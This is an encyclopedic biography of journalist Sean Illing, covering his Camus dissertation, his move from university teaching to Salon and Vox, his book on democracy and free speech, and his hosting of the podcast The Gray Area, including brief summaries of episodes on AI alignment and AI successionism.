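# Sean Illing: From Political Philosophy to Vox and The Gray Area

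## Air Force service, doctorate and university teaching

Sean Illing is an American journalist who trained as a political theorist and taught university students before he became an interviewer. He writes for Vox, a US news site launched in 2014 to explain the news. He also hosts its podcast *The Gray Area*, where he talks with guests about culture, technology, politics and philosophy.

Illing grew up in Biloxi, on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi, but told the Louisiana news site Bayou Brief that he identified more with neighbouring Louisiana (*An Interview With Vox's Sean Illing*, 2017). He is a US Air Force veteran. Both Bayou Brief and Tulane University's *Sean Illing*, a profile for the university's book festival, mention his service but give no rank, job or dates. He reportedly served as a paramedic from 2002 to 2005, which would mean he left nine years before his doctorate, but the job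 and dates are less well supported than the service itself.

Louisiana State University (LSU), in Baton Rouge, awarded Illing a PhD in political science in 2014 for *Between nihilism and transcendence*, a dissertation on the French writer Albert Camus. Cecil Eubanks chaired the committee. Tulane lists the degree as a "PhD in Political Theory", and other sources call it "political science and philosophy". Political theory is the branch of political science that studies ideas such as justice, freedom and democracy, largely through philosophical texts, so "political theory" names his specialty and "political science" the degree. LSU's *Alumni*, a list of the university's former political theory students, also lists his PhD under political science and describes the dissertation as a study of Camus's "political morality".

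Illing told Bayou Brief that the years he spent "toiling" on his dissertation were among the best of his life, and that he was absurdly lucky someone paid him a little to do it. He also named Wayne Parent, at LSU, as a mentor and said he would have had no idea what to do with himself without Parent's help.

### Camus between Nietzsche and Dostoevsky

The dissertation is about the influence of the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche and the Russian novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky on Camus (1913–1960), who read both for most of his life. Illing argues that they largely set the problems Camus worked on. Scholars already knew about the connection, but in Illing's view they had either treated it as part of general accounts of modern thought or focused on the literary themes the writers share. He wanted to bring out its political side.

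Camus started from what he called the absurd, in which people look for meaning in the world and do not find it. One way out is transcendence, an appeal to a source of meaning beyond human life, such as God. Another is nihilism, the view that nothing has inherent value or meaning. Camus could accept neither, which explains Illing's title.

Camus agreed with Nietzsche that once Europeans stop believing in God, the values that depended on God lose their basis, and that pretending otherwise only delays the trouble. Like Nietzsche, he also refused to look for comfort in another world. *Überwindungen des Nihilismus*, a study of how Kierkegaard, Nietzsche and Camus tried to overcome nihilism, makes clearer where the two differed. In Camus's reading, Nietzsche affirmed this world unconditionally and so ended up abolishing both the absurd and rebellion, since someone who affirms everything has no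 grounds for objecting to anything, including murder.

Dostoevsky gave him the political half of the problem. In *The Possessed*, a novel about a cell of Russian revolutionaries, a theorist named Shigalyov starts from unlimited freedom and, to his own dismay, arrives at unlimited despotism. Camus treated Shigalyov as a forecast of the twentieth century in *The Rebel*, his 1951 book on revolution.

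In *The Rebel*, Camus explains how nihilism can lead to political killing, even though a nihilist might just stay at home and the people who ran the twentieth century's terror mostly had strong beliefs. He argues roughly that if no value stands above human beings, nothing rules out killing them. Ideology then replaces God with a goal inside history, such as the classless society. Since all value now lies in that future goal, it justifies any sacrifice and living people have no worth apart from it, so a state can kill them with a clear conscience. The fanatic and the nihilist therefore agree that the people in front of them have no worth of their own. Illing reads this reasoning as a product of Camus's long argument with Nietzsche and Dostoevsky, and claims that scholars have undervalued it as political thought.

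The alternative is revolt, which for Camus meant resisting injustice and meaninglessness while accepting moral limits on how one resists. Those limits come from the act of resisting itself. When a slave who has obeyed for years refuses an order, the slave sets a limit on the master's power and claims that there is something in a human being that a master may not violate. People will sometimes die for that claim, which suggests that they don't think this value belongs to them alone. The value doesn't depend on God, and it protects the master too, so a rebel who starts to treat other people as material destroys the basis for the rebellion. If rebellion could found a philosophy, Camus wrote, it would be one "of limits, of calculated ignorance, and of risk".

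Illing concludes that this philosophy, "although limited", gives a humane picture of justice and a real alternative to the extremes of ideological politics. He ranks Camus among the most important moral and political voices of the century.

### Ivan, Zossima and *The Plague*

In April 2015, the University of Notre Dame journal *The Review of Politics* published Illing's article *Between Nihilism and Transcendence*, which focuses on Dostoevsky rather than Nietzsche. Illing argues that Dostoevsky's accounts of religious transcendence and political nihilism shaped Camus's idea of revolt in crucial ways. He also argues that the tension between nihilism and transcendence in Camus matches a dispute between Ivan Karamazov and Father Zossima in *The Brothers Karamazov*, and that Camus used his novel *The Plague* (1947) to bridge the divide.

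Ivan is an intellectual who objects less to God's existence than to the world God made. Out of pity, he collects cases of cruelty to children, and he tells his brother Alyosha that no future harmony could be worth the suffering of one tortured child. He says he is returning his ticket to that harmony. He also holds that without immortality everything is permitted. The servant Smerdyakov acts on this idea and kills the brothers' father, and Ivan goes mad.

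Zossima, an old monk, describes a way to live rather than trying to refute Ivan. He teaches that each person is responsible for everyone else and that love has to be active and daily. This teaching depends entirely on faith in God and in immortality, which Camus did not have. On Illing's reading, neither character can solve Camus's problem, which is how to keep Ivan's refusal without accepting that "everything is permitted", and something close to Zossima's love without believing in Zossima's God.

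In *The Plague*, the authorities seal off the Algerian city of Oran during an epidemic. Bernard Rieux, a doctor, keeps treating patients he mostly cannot save, while Father Paneloux, a Jesuit, preaches that the disease is a punishment. After the two men watch a magistrate's small son die slowly, Rieux tells the priest that he will refuse until his own death to love a creation in which children suffer like this. This is nearly the same protest as Ivan Karamazov's, but Rieux doesn't take it as permission to do whatever he likes. He goes back to work and takes the priest along as a colleague. His friend Jean Tarrou, who has organised volunteer squads to fight the epidemic, asks whether a person can be a saint without God, which is more or less Zossima's ideal without the transcendence.

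Illing sees in these scenes a distinct vision of revolt and what it requires of people in practice. In support, he cites a notebook entry from October 1946, shortly before the novel came out, in which Camus set out to show that "the logic of revolt rejects blood and selfish motives". In the same entry, Camus defines compassion literally, as suffering together. Illing finds the idea again in Camus's last, unfinished novel, *The First Man*, whose hero reaches a kind of earthly transcendence when he imagines himself reborn in the eyes of other people.

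The evidence is strong for Ivan, since Camus returned to him constantly in essays, fiction and notebooks, but thin for Zossima. Illing admits in a note that *The Rebel* contains just one direct reference to the monk. He argues that Camus was in dialogue with the attitudes the two characters represent, whether or not he named them, and that a man who read *The Brothers Karamazov* with passion for much of his adult life probably absorbed both sides of it. That seems fair, but the second claim then works better as a way of laying out Camus's problem than as a claim about influence, which is plausible for Ivan and close to guesswork for Zossima.

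Illing credits Phillip Rein with pointing towards the idea of Camus as Dostoevsky's secular counterpart in 1969. On this reading, Dostoevsky tries to prove through Christianity that values exist, while Camus tries to show that revolt is the only recourse in a world without faith. Illing adds the pairing of Ivan with Zossima and the attention to politics.

*The Plague* has a harder problem as a model of political action. A disease is a convenient enemy because people can fight it without shooting anyone. The doctor never has to decide what he may do to people who stand in the way of a just cause, which is the subject of *The Rebel*.

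### The quarrel over limits

Jean-Paul Sartre, the French philosopher and for some years Camus's friend, made a related complaint. The two fell out over *The Rebel*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Camus*, Camus became the leading voice of the anti-Communist left and Sartre of the pro-Communist left. Illing addresses Sartre's side of the dispute in his article. Sartre held that political rebels cannot "budge without shaking society" and that their objective situation makes them revolutionaries. On that view, lecturing workers or colonial subjects about limits misses the point, because they do not choose how radical to be when their society has left them no moderate way to act.

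Illing replies that Camus never overlooked material conditions. In *The Rebel*, Camus writes that rebellion exists because falsehood, injustice and violence are part of the rebel's condition. His question was how best to respond to them. Illing's reply answers the charge that Camus ignored these conditions well enough, but it is weaker against the stronger form of Sartre's point, that some conditions allow no effective response within the limits Camus set.

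Algeria was an awkward test case because Camus came from the settler population of what was then a French colony. He condemned the violence of both sides in the war of independence. In a speech in Algiers on 22 January 1956, which Illing quotes, he described an "infernal dialectic" in which whatever kills one side also kills the other, and each justifies its violence by pointing to the other's. To defend Camus, Illing writes that as soon as Algeria won independence in 1962, the new president, Ahmed Ben Bella, began a violent purge of those in the ruling National Liberation Front whom he thought willing to negotiate with the French.

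The purge supports Camus's fear of what armed movements become once they win, but the events of 1962 cannot show whether restraint would have ended colonial rule. Someone who thinks only force could have ended it may accept all of Illing's facts here and still side with Sartre.

A second difficulty concerns the foundations of Camus's ethics. Illing describes this ethics by drawing on the Camus scholar David Sprintzen, who argues that Camus makes conditional value claims (if you want this, you must take that into account) rather than deducing rules of action. The "if" itself can never be proved. This reading is attractive and fits Camus's dislike of systems, but it makes revolt a weak answer to a consistent nihilist, who can reject the "if." Revolt binds people who already care about living alongside others. Perhaps that is enough for politics, where most people do care and the danger is that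 they will talk themselves out of it.

Eubanks, Illing's committee chair, had read Camus this way in a 1999 article with Peter Petrakis, who had earned his LSU doctorate the year before. They argued that revolt can dignify human life and even create "a community of shared pathos" if it stays moderate, but that without moderation it turns against living people. Illing cites the passage as well put and reaches a similar conclusion. His argument is most distinctive in its use of Dostoevsky to get there.

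### The book

Academica Press, a small academic publisher in Washington, published the dissertation as a book, *Prophets of Nihilism*, in 2017. The 225-page hardcover was priced at $99.95, which suggests a market of university libraries more than general readers. The publisher's summary follows the dissertation abstract almost sentence for sentence, with the same three reasons for studying Camus alongside the other two and the same conclusion about revolt, so the argument seems to have changed little in the three years between dissertation and book.

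Sources disagree on when Illing's book was published. Academica, the publisher, gives 15 December 2017. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, gives 2018, and the Portobello Bookshop lists the book as *The Prophets of Nihilism*, with the extra article in the title, and dates it 30 March 2018. December 2017 is the better date because the publisher is best placed to know when it released the book, and it is not unusual for a bookseller's date to differ by a few months. A citation that gives 2018 refers to the same work.

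Illing was a journalist by then, but he later returned to the subject in a Vox Conversations episode on Camus, the absurd and the roots of political nihilism. He spoke with the scholar Robert Zaretsky, whose book on Camus he had cited in the 2015 article.

### Teaching

Illing's teaching is less well documented than his research. HuffPost's *Sean D. Illing*, a contributor biography from his time as a freelance writer in Baton Rouge, describes him as teaching political theory at LSU. The biography is undated and gives no job title. Lamar White, who knew Illing in Baton Rouge and later interviewed him for Bayou Brief, writes that he was an adjunct, meaning he was hired by the course or on a short contract. White places this just before Illing's move to Washington and national journalism, so at least some of the teaching probably came after the doctorate or near its end.

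He reportedly also taught at Loyola University New Orleans. White and Illing discuss his academic career at some length in the Bayou Brief interview without mentioning Loyola, and HuffPost mentions only LSU. The Loyola post is quite possible, since adjuncts often work at more than one university and New Orleans is within driving distance of Baton Rouge. But only the LSU post is supported by a biography written while he held it.

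Illing has described himself as a "failed professor" because he never got a tenure-track job, the kind that can lead to a permanent post. He told Bayou Brief that he had loved teaching and his students. He sometimes wondered whether the doctorate had been worth it, but he would not change it, because it had made him "a better thinker, writer and skeptic".

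## From university teaching to Salon and Vox

In the June 2017 Bayou Brief interview, Lamar White asked Illing why he had decided to leave academia for journalism. Illing replied, "I didn't decide to leave academia; academia decided it didn't need me." He said universities had little demand for political philosophers and no longer made teaching a priority. When he realised that no tenure-track job was coming, he had no idea what to do.

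He added that he had always wanted to be a writer but had not known how to start in journalism, so the job market pushed him towards something he already wanted. White remembered that when they first met in person, Illing was already warning him that the market was soul-crushing. White had just enrolled in a PhD programme at LSU, which he left after one semester.

Illing expressed doubts about whether the PhD was worth it, but in the same interview he said he got the Vox job because of his academic background. The degree did not lead to the career he had trained for, though it helped him into one he could not have planned on. This is his own explanation of why Vox hired him, but it is easy to believe, since he spent much of the job questioning professors about their books.

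### From a blog to Salon

White said they were introduced a little over two years before the interview, or around the spring of 2015. Illing had just launched a blog, and *The Times-Picayune*, the New Orleans daily, had printed a few of his letters. That April, *The Review of Politics* published his article on Camus and Dostoevsky. His HuffPost biography calls him editor-in-chief of the blog, cosmopoliticsblog.com, which White described as self-publishing.

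His wife, Lauren, had encouraged him to blog and freelance, just to see what would happen. So had Bob Mann, who taught journalism at LSU and who, in Illing's words, took a chance on "a weirdo he knew nothing about". Mann helped him pitch a column on climate change and asked White to approach his contacts at the online magazines Salon and Slate, which White did. White, who interviewed Illing in 2017, had therefore helped start the career he was asking about, and he joked about it ("You're welcome"). His questions are friendly and he doesn't test Illing's account, but he witnessed this part of it himself. Neither man mentions whether or where the column ran.

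The other helper was Scott Eric Kaufman, an assistant editor at Salon who worked from a house in Prairieville, a few miles south of Baton Rouge. Like Illing, he had moved from academia to journalism. According to his Salon profile, he wrote a dissertation on non-Darwinian evolutionary theory in American popular culture and taught at a university before he "thought better of it". When Illing began to publish at Salon, four people in Baton Rouge were writing for it in some capacity, and they occasionally met for drinks. Kaufman died in November 2016, aged 39. Illing told White that Kaufman had "absolutely" changed his life by helping him break into journalism, and that he had made sure Kaufman knew it.

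Illing also wrote for HuffPost, Slate and the left-wing site Alternet. He became a staff writer at Salon and moved to Washington. In July 2016, about fifteen months after the letters to the newspaper, he attended both parties' national conventions. "My luck exceeds my talent," he said of this period. He was lucky partly because a Salon editor lived near him in his university town.

### Interviews at Vox

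Vox hired Illing in 2016, according to *Vox promotes Grady and Illing to senior correspondents, Romano to staff writer* (Ahmed, 2022), a notice on a site that covers business journalism. The month is less certain, but he probably went to the July conventions for Salon, which would put the move in the second half of the year. By June 2017 he was Vox's interviews writer, producing mainly edited question-and-answer articles. Ahmed also lists Loyola University New Orleans, along with LSU, among the places where he had taught, which gives the Loyola post firmer support.

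His guests were often scholars with a new book. In *Two eminent political scientists*, from early in Donald Trump's first term, he interviewed Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels about *Democracy for Realists*. Their book argues that most voters pay little attention to politics and choose by social identity and party loyalty. It rejects the comforting idea that citizens have policy preferences and elect leaders who carry them out. In his introduction, Illing summarizes this thesis and draws his own conclusion that direct democracy will sooner or later produce a grossly unfit leader, and that the United States now had one.

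Illing's questions come from inside the discipline. He brought up *The Macro Polity*, a 2002 book he had read in graduate school, which argues that voters behave sensibly as a group even though most of them are uninformed as individuals. If 90 voters in 100 guess at random, they split about 45 to 45, and the ten who know something decide the result. Bartels replied that this works only when the errors fall evenly on both sides. If a candidate's charm tilts the guessers 51 to 39, the informed ten can all vote the other way and still lose by two. Achen's example was Warren Harding, who won the largest two-party share of any presidential candidate in the twentieth century because, Achen said, people found him charming and "all made the same mistake at the same time".

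Illing then defended voters a second time, saying that shortcuts, such as following a party leader they trust, let them choose more or less reasonably. Bartels answered that the voters who know which cues to trust are mostly the better-informed ones, so shortcuts give the least help to the voters who need them most. Achen said that people are good at picking out who is on their side. Illing suggested instead that they pick out those who *appear* to be on their side and "play the right rhetorical game", and Achen agreed. When Illing described their view of elections as a coin toss, Bartels said that income growth and the governing party's time in office predict a good deal, and that chance mainly decides close races.

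He also asked what data they had. Bartels listed several cases, including a drop in Woodrow Wilson's vote on the Jersey Shore in 1916 after a series of shark attacks, which no president could have prevented. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later re-examined the shark case and found little evidence of an effect. Interviews are a weak way to check data. Illing could draw out an argument and test its logic, but he could hardly rerun the statistics during a conversation, so readers had to take the numbers on trust. He also let some claims pass that he might have challenged. When Achen credited New Jersey's good schools and lack of measles outbreaks to rules that make it harder for voters to harm themselves, Illing's next question was about identity politics.

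He may have challenged it in a part that he cut. He interviewed the ethnographer Ghodsee in 2018 about her book *Why Women Have Better Sex Under Socialism*. That December, she wrote on her blog that they had talked for an hour on the phone, and she praised his "amazing job of condensing" the conversation into something short and readable. An hour of talk is roughly nine thousand words, so a short interview has to leave most of it out. Ghodsee had a book to promote and good reason to be gracious, but a guest is also the person most likely to notice if an edit has distorted her meaning.

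### The Yale meeting

Illing also covered a conference that Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, held at Yale University on 6 October 2017. The headline of his article, *20 of America's top political scientists gathered to discuss our democracy*, continues "They're scared," but the text is calmer. He wrote that nearly everyone agreed American democracy was eroding but nobody thought the end was near, and that the speakers saw the courts, the press and (mostly) Congress as still functioning.

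The speakers disagreed about what drives the erosion. Nancy Bermeo, who taught politics at Princeton and Harvard, objected to the word "collapse" because it leaves out human will. In her account, people in power take democratic institutions for granted, lose touch with voters and push policies that serve themselves, which over time produces an angry, divided society. Daniel Ziblatt of Harvard stressed what he called "the soft guardrails of democracy", unwritten rules such as respect for a free press, which politicians in dying democracies break first.

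Adam Przeworski, a democratic theorist at New York University, began with the economy, arguing that democracies do well as long as people believe they can improve their lot. In 1970, 90 per cent of American 30-year-olds were better off than their parents had been at that age, but by 2010 only half were. Illing added that 60 per cent of Americans expected their children to be worse off. He gave the European figure as 64 per cent, however, so this pessimism cannot by itself explain anything peculiar to the United States. He also thought stagnant pay was probably connected to a rise in racial hostility on the right, though this was a guess.

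Illing found the historian Timothy Snyder's talk, on how leaders place their citizens in time, among the most interesting. Snyder argued that "Make America Great Again" points voters towards a lost past, and that the leader never has to deliver anything because nobody can bring the past back. Illing raised the objection that a voter who wants to restore an older America also wants a better future and is just using the past as a model. Snyder's argument still holds if the promises are impossible to keep, but it is weaker for promises a government can carry out, such as a new trade policy.

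Raw Story picked up the article in 2017 under the title *'Democracy will be toast'*, taken from a remark by Yascha Mounk, then a lecturer at Harvard. It reported that the scholars mostly saw a decline that could end in dictatorship. But Mounk had said that democracy would be toast *if* current trends continued for another 20 or 30 years, and Illing had written that no one at the meeting went as far as predicting that the system would implode.

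### *The Paradox of Democracy*

Vox promoted Illing from senior writer to senior correspondent in May 2022, though the notes to his show still listed him as "Interviews Writer" that July. In June 2022 the University of Chicago Press published *The Paradox of Democracy*, which he wrote with Zac Gershberg, who teaches journalism and media studies at Idaho State University.

In the introduction, which WBUR's *The paradox* (2022) reprinted in part, Gershberg and Illing define democracy as "an open communicative culture". Most writers identify it with institutions such as elections and the rule of law. Gershberg and Illing treat minority rights, the rule of law and the peaceful transfer of power as part of liberalism, which a democracy may or may not adopt.

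A democracy has to let citizens speak and try to persuade one another, but nothing guarantees that the most persuasive speaker is honest or wants democracy to continue. An enemy of open debate can therefore win power through open debate. A government could prevent this by deciding who may speak, but then it would be giving up what it meant to protect. *The Paradox of Democracy* concludes that nobody can resolve this tension and that democracies have to live with it.

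They take their terms from ancient Athens. *Isegoria* was the equal right of citizens to take part in public debate, and *parrhesia* was the freedom to say anything to anyone, which also allowed demagoguery in the assembly. The Athenian assembly once voted to replace itself with an oligarchy.

New media periodically make the problem worse, because each one brings in new speakers and styles of persuasion faster than politicians and citizens can adapt. Print fed both the Enlightenment and the turmoil after the French Revolution, and the telegraph and cheap newspapers spread both liberal ideas and nationalism. Samuel Morse hoped his telegraph would help end war. In his summary of *The Paradox of Democracy* for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service, Illing points out that Morse had written conspiracy theories about Catholics for a New York paper in the 1830s. This detail slightly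 weakens the book's argument, because Morse spread those theories without the telegraph, which carried its first message in 1844.

Some of the book grew out of the Vox interviews. Its description of the "folk theory" of democracy, in which voters choose leaders to carry out their preferences, repeats a sentence from Illing's introduction to Achen and Bartels almost word for word. His remark to Achen about the "rhetorical game" is close to the book's main idea. His view, or at least his emphasis, had also changed. In 2017 he told White that the only antidote to "bullshit" was truth, but five years later he wrote that "persuasion, not truth, reigns supreme" in a free society. A journalist can believe both, but the second leaves much less hope that good reporting will be enough.

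### Fascism as a test of the thesis

The book's most serious example is the rise of fascism. Gershberg and Illing treat fascism less as a form of government than as a way of getting power, in which a propaganda campaign uses mass media to overcome democracy. Benito Mussolini used a Milan newspaper and open-air rallies, and in 1922 the prospect of a fascist march on Rome frightened Italy's leaders into handing him the government. Adolf Hitler's attempted coup in Munich failed in 1923, but he used his treason trial to publicize his views. After another decade of propaganda, conservative politicians invited him into office because they thought they could control him.

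The case fits the thesis because both men used freedoms they meant to abolish. But in both countries the last step was a decision by a few established politicians, who could have refused. That is nearer to Bermeo's point at Yale, that people dismantle democracies, than to an explanation based on media. Radio also fits the thesis badly. Gershberg and Illing name it with cinema as an essential platform for European fascists, but the German state controlled broadcasting and largely kept the Nazis off it before 1933. Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that access to radio lowered the Nazi vote in those years, and that the effect reversed once Hitler was chancellor and controlled broadcasting. This gives some support to the idea that gatekeepers can protect a democracy, but it also means that the newest medium of the day did not bring the Nazis to power.

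The book compares the American and French revolutions. Both countries had a fierce partisan press, but the United States got through it and France went into the Terror. If the same medium can accompany either outcome, something else made the difference, and a theory centred on communication needs to explain what. Illing answers that new media can serve good or bad ends, with "no guarantees". That is surely right, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, since it fits both a stable democracy and a ruined one. The book's claim that wider access to media makes a society more open to demagogues is riskier, because historians could test it. German radio before 1933 counts against it, although the state controlled what listeners heard.

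### Defence and reception

Illing defended the book on two podcasts in late July 2022, neither of them hostile. On 25 July, Margaret Sullivan, media columnist at *The Washington Post*, interviewed him on his own podcast. The next day he appeared on the *New York Times* podcast of Ezra Klein, a co-founder of Vox. They discussed what Trump had understood about the media age that the media had not, and whether a healthier politics is possible with present technology. The programme notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *The Mid-Century Media Theorists Who Saw What Was Coming* also list the success of "flood the zone", the strategy of Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, which Illing had covered in an earlier Vox essay. The strategy is to put out so much material that people give up sorting the true from the false, so open communication does damage without persuading anyone of anything in particular.

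Sullivan pressed him on how worried he was, given that he thought turmoil was normal for democracies. In the edited text, *Free speech is essential for democracy. Could it also be democracy's downfall?* (2022), Illing replied that he was worried, and that people who confuse democracy with liberalism defend liberalism badly. He said that Democrats accept liberal constraints while Republicans just go after power, citing the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. The example is debatable because the justices who overturned *Roe* had reached the Supreme Court through the constitutional procedure, even if Senate Republicans had used that procedure aggressively.

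He also told Sullivan that the *age* of liberal democracy is over, though he "would never claim" that liberal democracy itself is dead. He meant the post-war decades when a small number of editors and broadcasters decided what reached the public. The book's introduction says more bluntly that liberal democracy "as a culturally dominant time" is already dead, which, read closely, is consistent with what he told Sullivan. Ophir (2023), reviewing the book in the *International Journal of Communication*, compared the process to an autoimmune disease.

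Arc Digital's review, *Can the Information Age Handle Democracy?*, called the book a "passionately argued defense of the democratic public sphere" and "icily brutal". Kirkus Reviews found the history dense. Raymond Brescia, a law professor, published a 47-page article about the book, *The Paradox of The Paradox of Democracy*, in the *Dickinson Law Review* in 2023.

Gershberg and Illing's definition of democracy may be the most vulnerable part of their argument. They assign free expression to democracy and legal protections to liberalism. But a right to speak is weak if a majority can withdraw it at will. Their own example of Socrates suggests this, since an Athenian jury condemned him in a city proud of its free speech. If open communication needs courts and minority rights to last, then some liberalism is already part of democracy as they define it. They could reply that this dependence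 is what makes democracy fragile, but then the two ideas are less separate than their argument requires.

When Sullivan asked for remedies, Illing warned that the problem "may not be fixable at all" but offered three. He thought civics lessons were mostly a waste of time and wanted every secondary school to teach how media and rhetoric manipulate people. He also wanted citizens to take part in politics rather than watch it. His third remedy was federal subsidies for local news, because people trust it more than national news and it connects politics to things they can see for themselves. The subsidy is open to an objection from Illing's own argument, since an elected demagogue would then control part of the local papers' income.

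Illing's last answer to Sullivan is close to his work on Camus. He told her that tolerance, respect for minority rights and love of truth are not inherent in democracy, and that "we bring those values" to it. The introduction had already compared democracy to the boulder of Sisyphus, the figure from Greek myth whom Camus made the hero of the absurd.

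## Hosting Vox Conversations and The Gray Area

Illing took over a podcast that already had an audience. Ezra Klein started it at Vox in 2016 as *The Ezra Klein Show*. Vox renamed it *Vox Conversations* after Klein left, and *The Gray Area* in October 2022. It kept the same podcast feed, so existing subscribers received the new episodes automatically. In December 2025 Vox was still distributing *The Gray Area* from an address ending in "theezrakleinshow", and in Apple's directory Vox lists the show's active years as 2016 to 2026.

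Because the show's feed also contains Klein's episodes, its totals are a poor measure of Illing's own following. In October 2025 the show had 77,381 subscribers on Castbox, one of many podcast apps, but some of them presumably came because of Klein and stayed. A year later the feed had 805 episodes, many of them Klein's.

Klein announced in November 2020 that he was moving to *The New York Times*, where he started another podcast under the old name. Illing appeared on that podcast in 2022 to discuss his book. Vox adopted the name *Vox Conversations* sometime between Klein's departure and July 2021, when it issued a press release "reintroducing" the show. A trade post from that month, Podcast Reports' *Vox Reintroduces Vox Conversations Podcast With New Hosts* (2021), combines the two titles as "Vox Conversations with Ezra Klein", apparently by mistake.

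### Sharing the show with Jamil Smith

The relaunch gave the podcast two regular hosts, Illing and Jamil Smith, Vox's senior correspondent for identity, culture and civil rights. They introduced themselves on Thursday 8 July 2021 in a conversation of about 22 minutes on how each had come to journalism and what makes a good interview. New episodes began the following Monday. Vox announced in its press release that Illing would host every Monday, half of the episodes, while Smith and guest hosts would alternate on Thursdays.

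Illing may have started hosting before Smith. Vox's press release called both men "new hosts", but in the notes to the introductory episode, Vox's *What makes a great conversation?* (2021), Illing welcomes Smith as "an additional regular host". That wording suggests that Illing was already hosting *Vox Conversations* in the months after Klein left, probably as one of several Vox journalists who took turns.

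The podcast covered a mix of subjects from the beginning. The first seven episodes after the introduction included one on how to forgive, one on the psychedelic drugs that the writer Michael Pollan studies, and one with the primatologist Jane Goodall on hope. In others, Smith talked to the novelist Kiese Laymon about revision, and the political scientist Alexander Wendt told Illing why he thinks aliens might already be here.

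*Vox Conversations* kept its name until the autumn of 2022. That year Illing interviewed Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who argued in a 1989 essay that liberal democracy had defeated its ideological rivals. They discussed Fukuyama's new book, *Liberalism and Its Discontents*, and whether he still held that view. Illing himself had just declared the age of liberal democracy over in *The Paradox of Democracy*. Vox listed Fukuyama's 1989 essay and the 1992 book that grew out of it in the episode notes.

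By October 2022, Illing was the only host Vox named. Smith stopped presenting sometime in the fifteen months between the relaunch and the new name, but the exact date and how Vox came to the decision are uncertain.

### Resisting certainty

Vox announced the new name on 11 October 2022 in a two-minute trailer, *Introducing The Gray Area* (2022). The show's motto was "Resist certainty, embrace ambiguity", and Vox offered "a space for real dialogue" without pretending to have the answers. Episodes would still come out twice a week, on Mondays and Thursdays. The motto is close to the "calculated ignorance" that Camus wanted in a philosophy of revolt.

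Two days later, Illing's first guest under the new name was the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who had written the book *Starry Messenger*. According to Vox (2022), Tyson thinks that if everyone took a more scientific approach to politics, many social problems would be easier to identify, talk about and solve. Illing challenged this claim, and they discussed the limits of science and politics.

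Tyson's case is strongest when he writes about identifying problems. Measurement can show that a disease is spreading or that pupils cannot read, regardless of what anyone wants to be true. Solving problems is harder, because people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about what to give up. Two voters can accept the same estimate of how many deaths a lockdown would prevent and differ on whether schools should close for it. Tyson could reply that much of what looks like a clash of values comes from ignorance, and that people would disagree less if everyone knew the facts, but the argument then depends on how much less they would disagree.

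Illing also doubted that good evidence always wins purely factual disputes, since it can lose them if *The Paradox of Democracy* is right about the power of persuasion. He approached Tyson as he had approached Achen and Bartels in print, by taking the main claim of a guest's book and looking for where it no longer holds.

The next episode, the following Monday, turned from the philosophy of science to how the movement behind the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 gathered strength.

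### Mondays and Fridays

By December 2025 the show had dropped from two episodes a week to one, released on Mondays, and early in 2026 it came out every other Monday. On 19 February 2026 Vox released a one-minute announcement, "Happy news from Sean", that the show would now appear every Monday and Friday, in audio and on YouTube. This returned the show to roughly its 2021 pace. The show already had video, as Vox had been sending listeners to YouTube since at least October 2025.

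Vox sold advertising on the show and offered paying members an ad-free version. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds policy research, supported some episodes with a grant, including an interview with Marc Dunkelman, who argues that the U.S. government can no longer build much because Americans have given so many people the power to block projects. Vox said it kept full discretion over the content.

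Between 20 February and 1 June 2026, the Monday guests were mostly philosophers, psychologists and authors writing on broad themes, while the Friday guests were mostly journalists discussing something in the news. Excluding one episode borrowed from another podcast, Monday episodes averaged about 48 minutes and Friday episodes about 41.

The philosopher Hanna Pickard was a Monday guest on 9 March. In her conversation with Illing for Vox, she argued that addiction is a form of behaviour, and that the two usual explanations of it, as a moral failing or as a brain disease that takes away a person's control, are both harmful mistakes. If addicts have no control, it is hard to explain how so many of them manage to stop. Weakness or selfishness alone also doesn't easily explain why they carry on when the drug is ruining their own lives. A view in between has to treat people as able to change without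 blaming them for the state they are in, which is hard to do in a clinic or a court.

Another philosopher, C. Thi Nguyen, had come on in February to talk about games. A game gives players a goal that they can drop when it ends, which is part of the pleasure. Nguyen complains that grades, likes, step counts and downloads work like game scores that nobody can drop, and that people gradually come to want the number instead of what it was supposed to measure. For example, a student who started out curious ends up wanting the grade.

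Illing revisited some subjects, including forgiveness. Myisha Cherry, who teaches philosophy at the University of California, Riverside, told him in December 2025 that Americans expect forgiveness too readily and that the expectation often falls on the most vulnerable people. They discussed the 2015 killings at a Black church in Charleston, and how holding someone accountable differs from reconciling with them or moving on. She returned in April 2026 to talk about forgiving oneself, and distinguished guilt, which can push a person to repair the damage, from shame, which mostly makes a person want to hide.

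Friday episodes let the show react to events. After the United States attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, Illing called Alex Ward, a national security reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, for what Vox described as an emergency episode, released on 6 March. The episode a week later, on the breakdown of the international order, showed why this speed was useful, because Vox had to explain that Illing had recorded it before the war began.

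The first regular Friday episode, on 20 February, was an argument about guns. Tyler Austin Harper, a writer at *The Atlantic*, discussed the killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis and asked how liberals who believe the country is sliding towards authoritarianism can also want the public to disarm. This is a good question for anyone whose case for gun control rests on trusting the state. But a liberal can fear the government and still doubt that private guns would restrain one with tanks and aircraft, while those guns continue to kill people in homes and schools. Showing that his opponents sound inconsistent is not enough for Harper to win the argument outright. He would also need to show that armed citizens make repression less likely.

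Two of the 28 episodes between 20 February and 1 June were mainly about AI. In March Illing talked to Kelsey Piper, a former Vox journalist, in "A brief update on the AI apocalypse". According to Vox's summary, they discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, and what "alignment" means, roughly the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Piper and Illing found the public debate stuck between panic and indifference. They were most concerned that powerful systems would spread into everything before anyone was ready. In April Katrina Manson of Bloomberg described Project Maven, which the Pentagon began as a way to analyse drone footage and expanded into a broader effort to bring AI into war. She and Illing discussed what it means to keep a "human in the loop" when the machine works faster than the human can check.

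A third AI episode, from early summer, was closer to Illing's academic work. In it, Vox reporter Sigal Samuel discussed "AI successionism", the belief that artificial intelligence is humanity's rightful successor. She and Illing traced it to religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. Camus had warned in *The Rebel* against putting a future goal in God's place. A successionist could fairly reply that resembling a religion does not make an idea false. The moral objection, that the people to be replaced have not agreed to it, is stronger.

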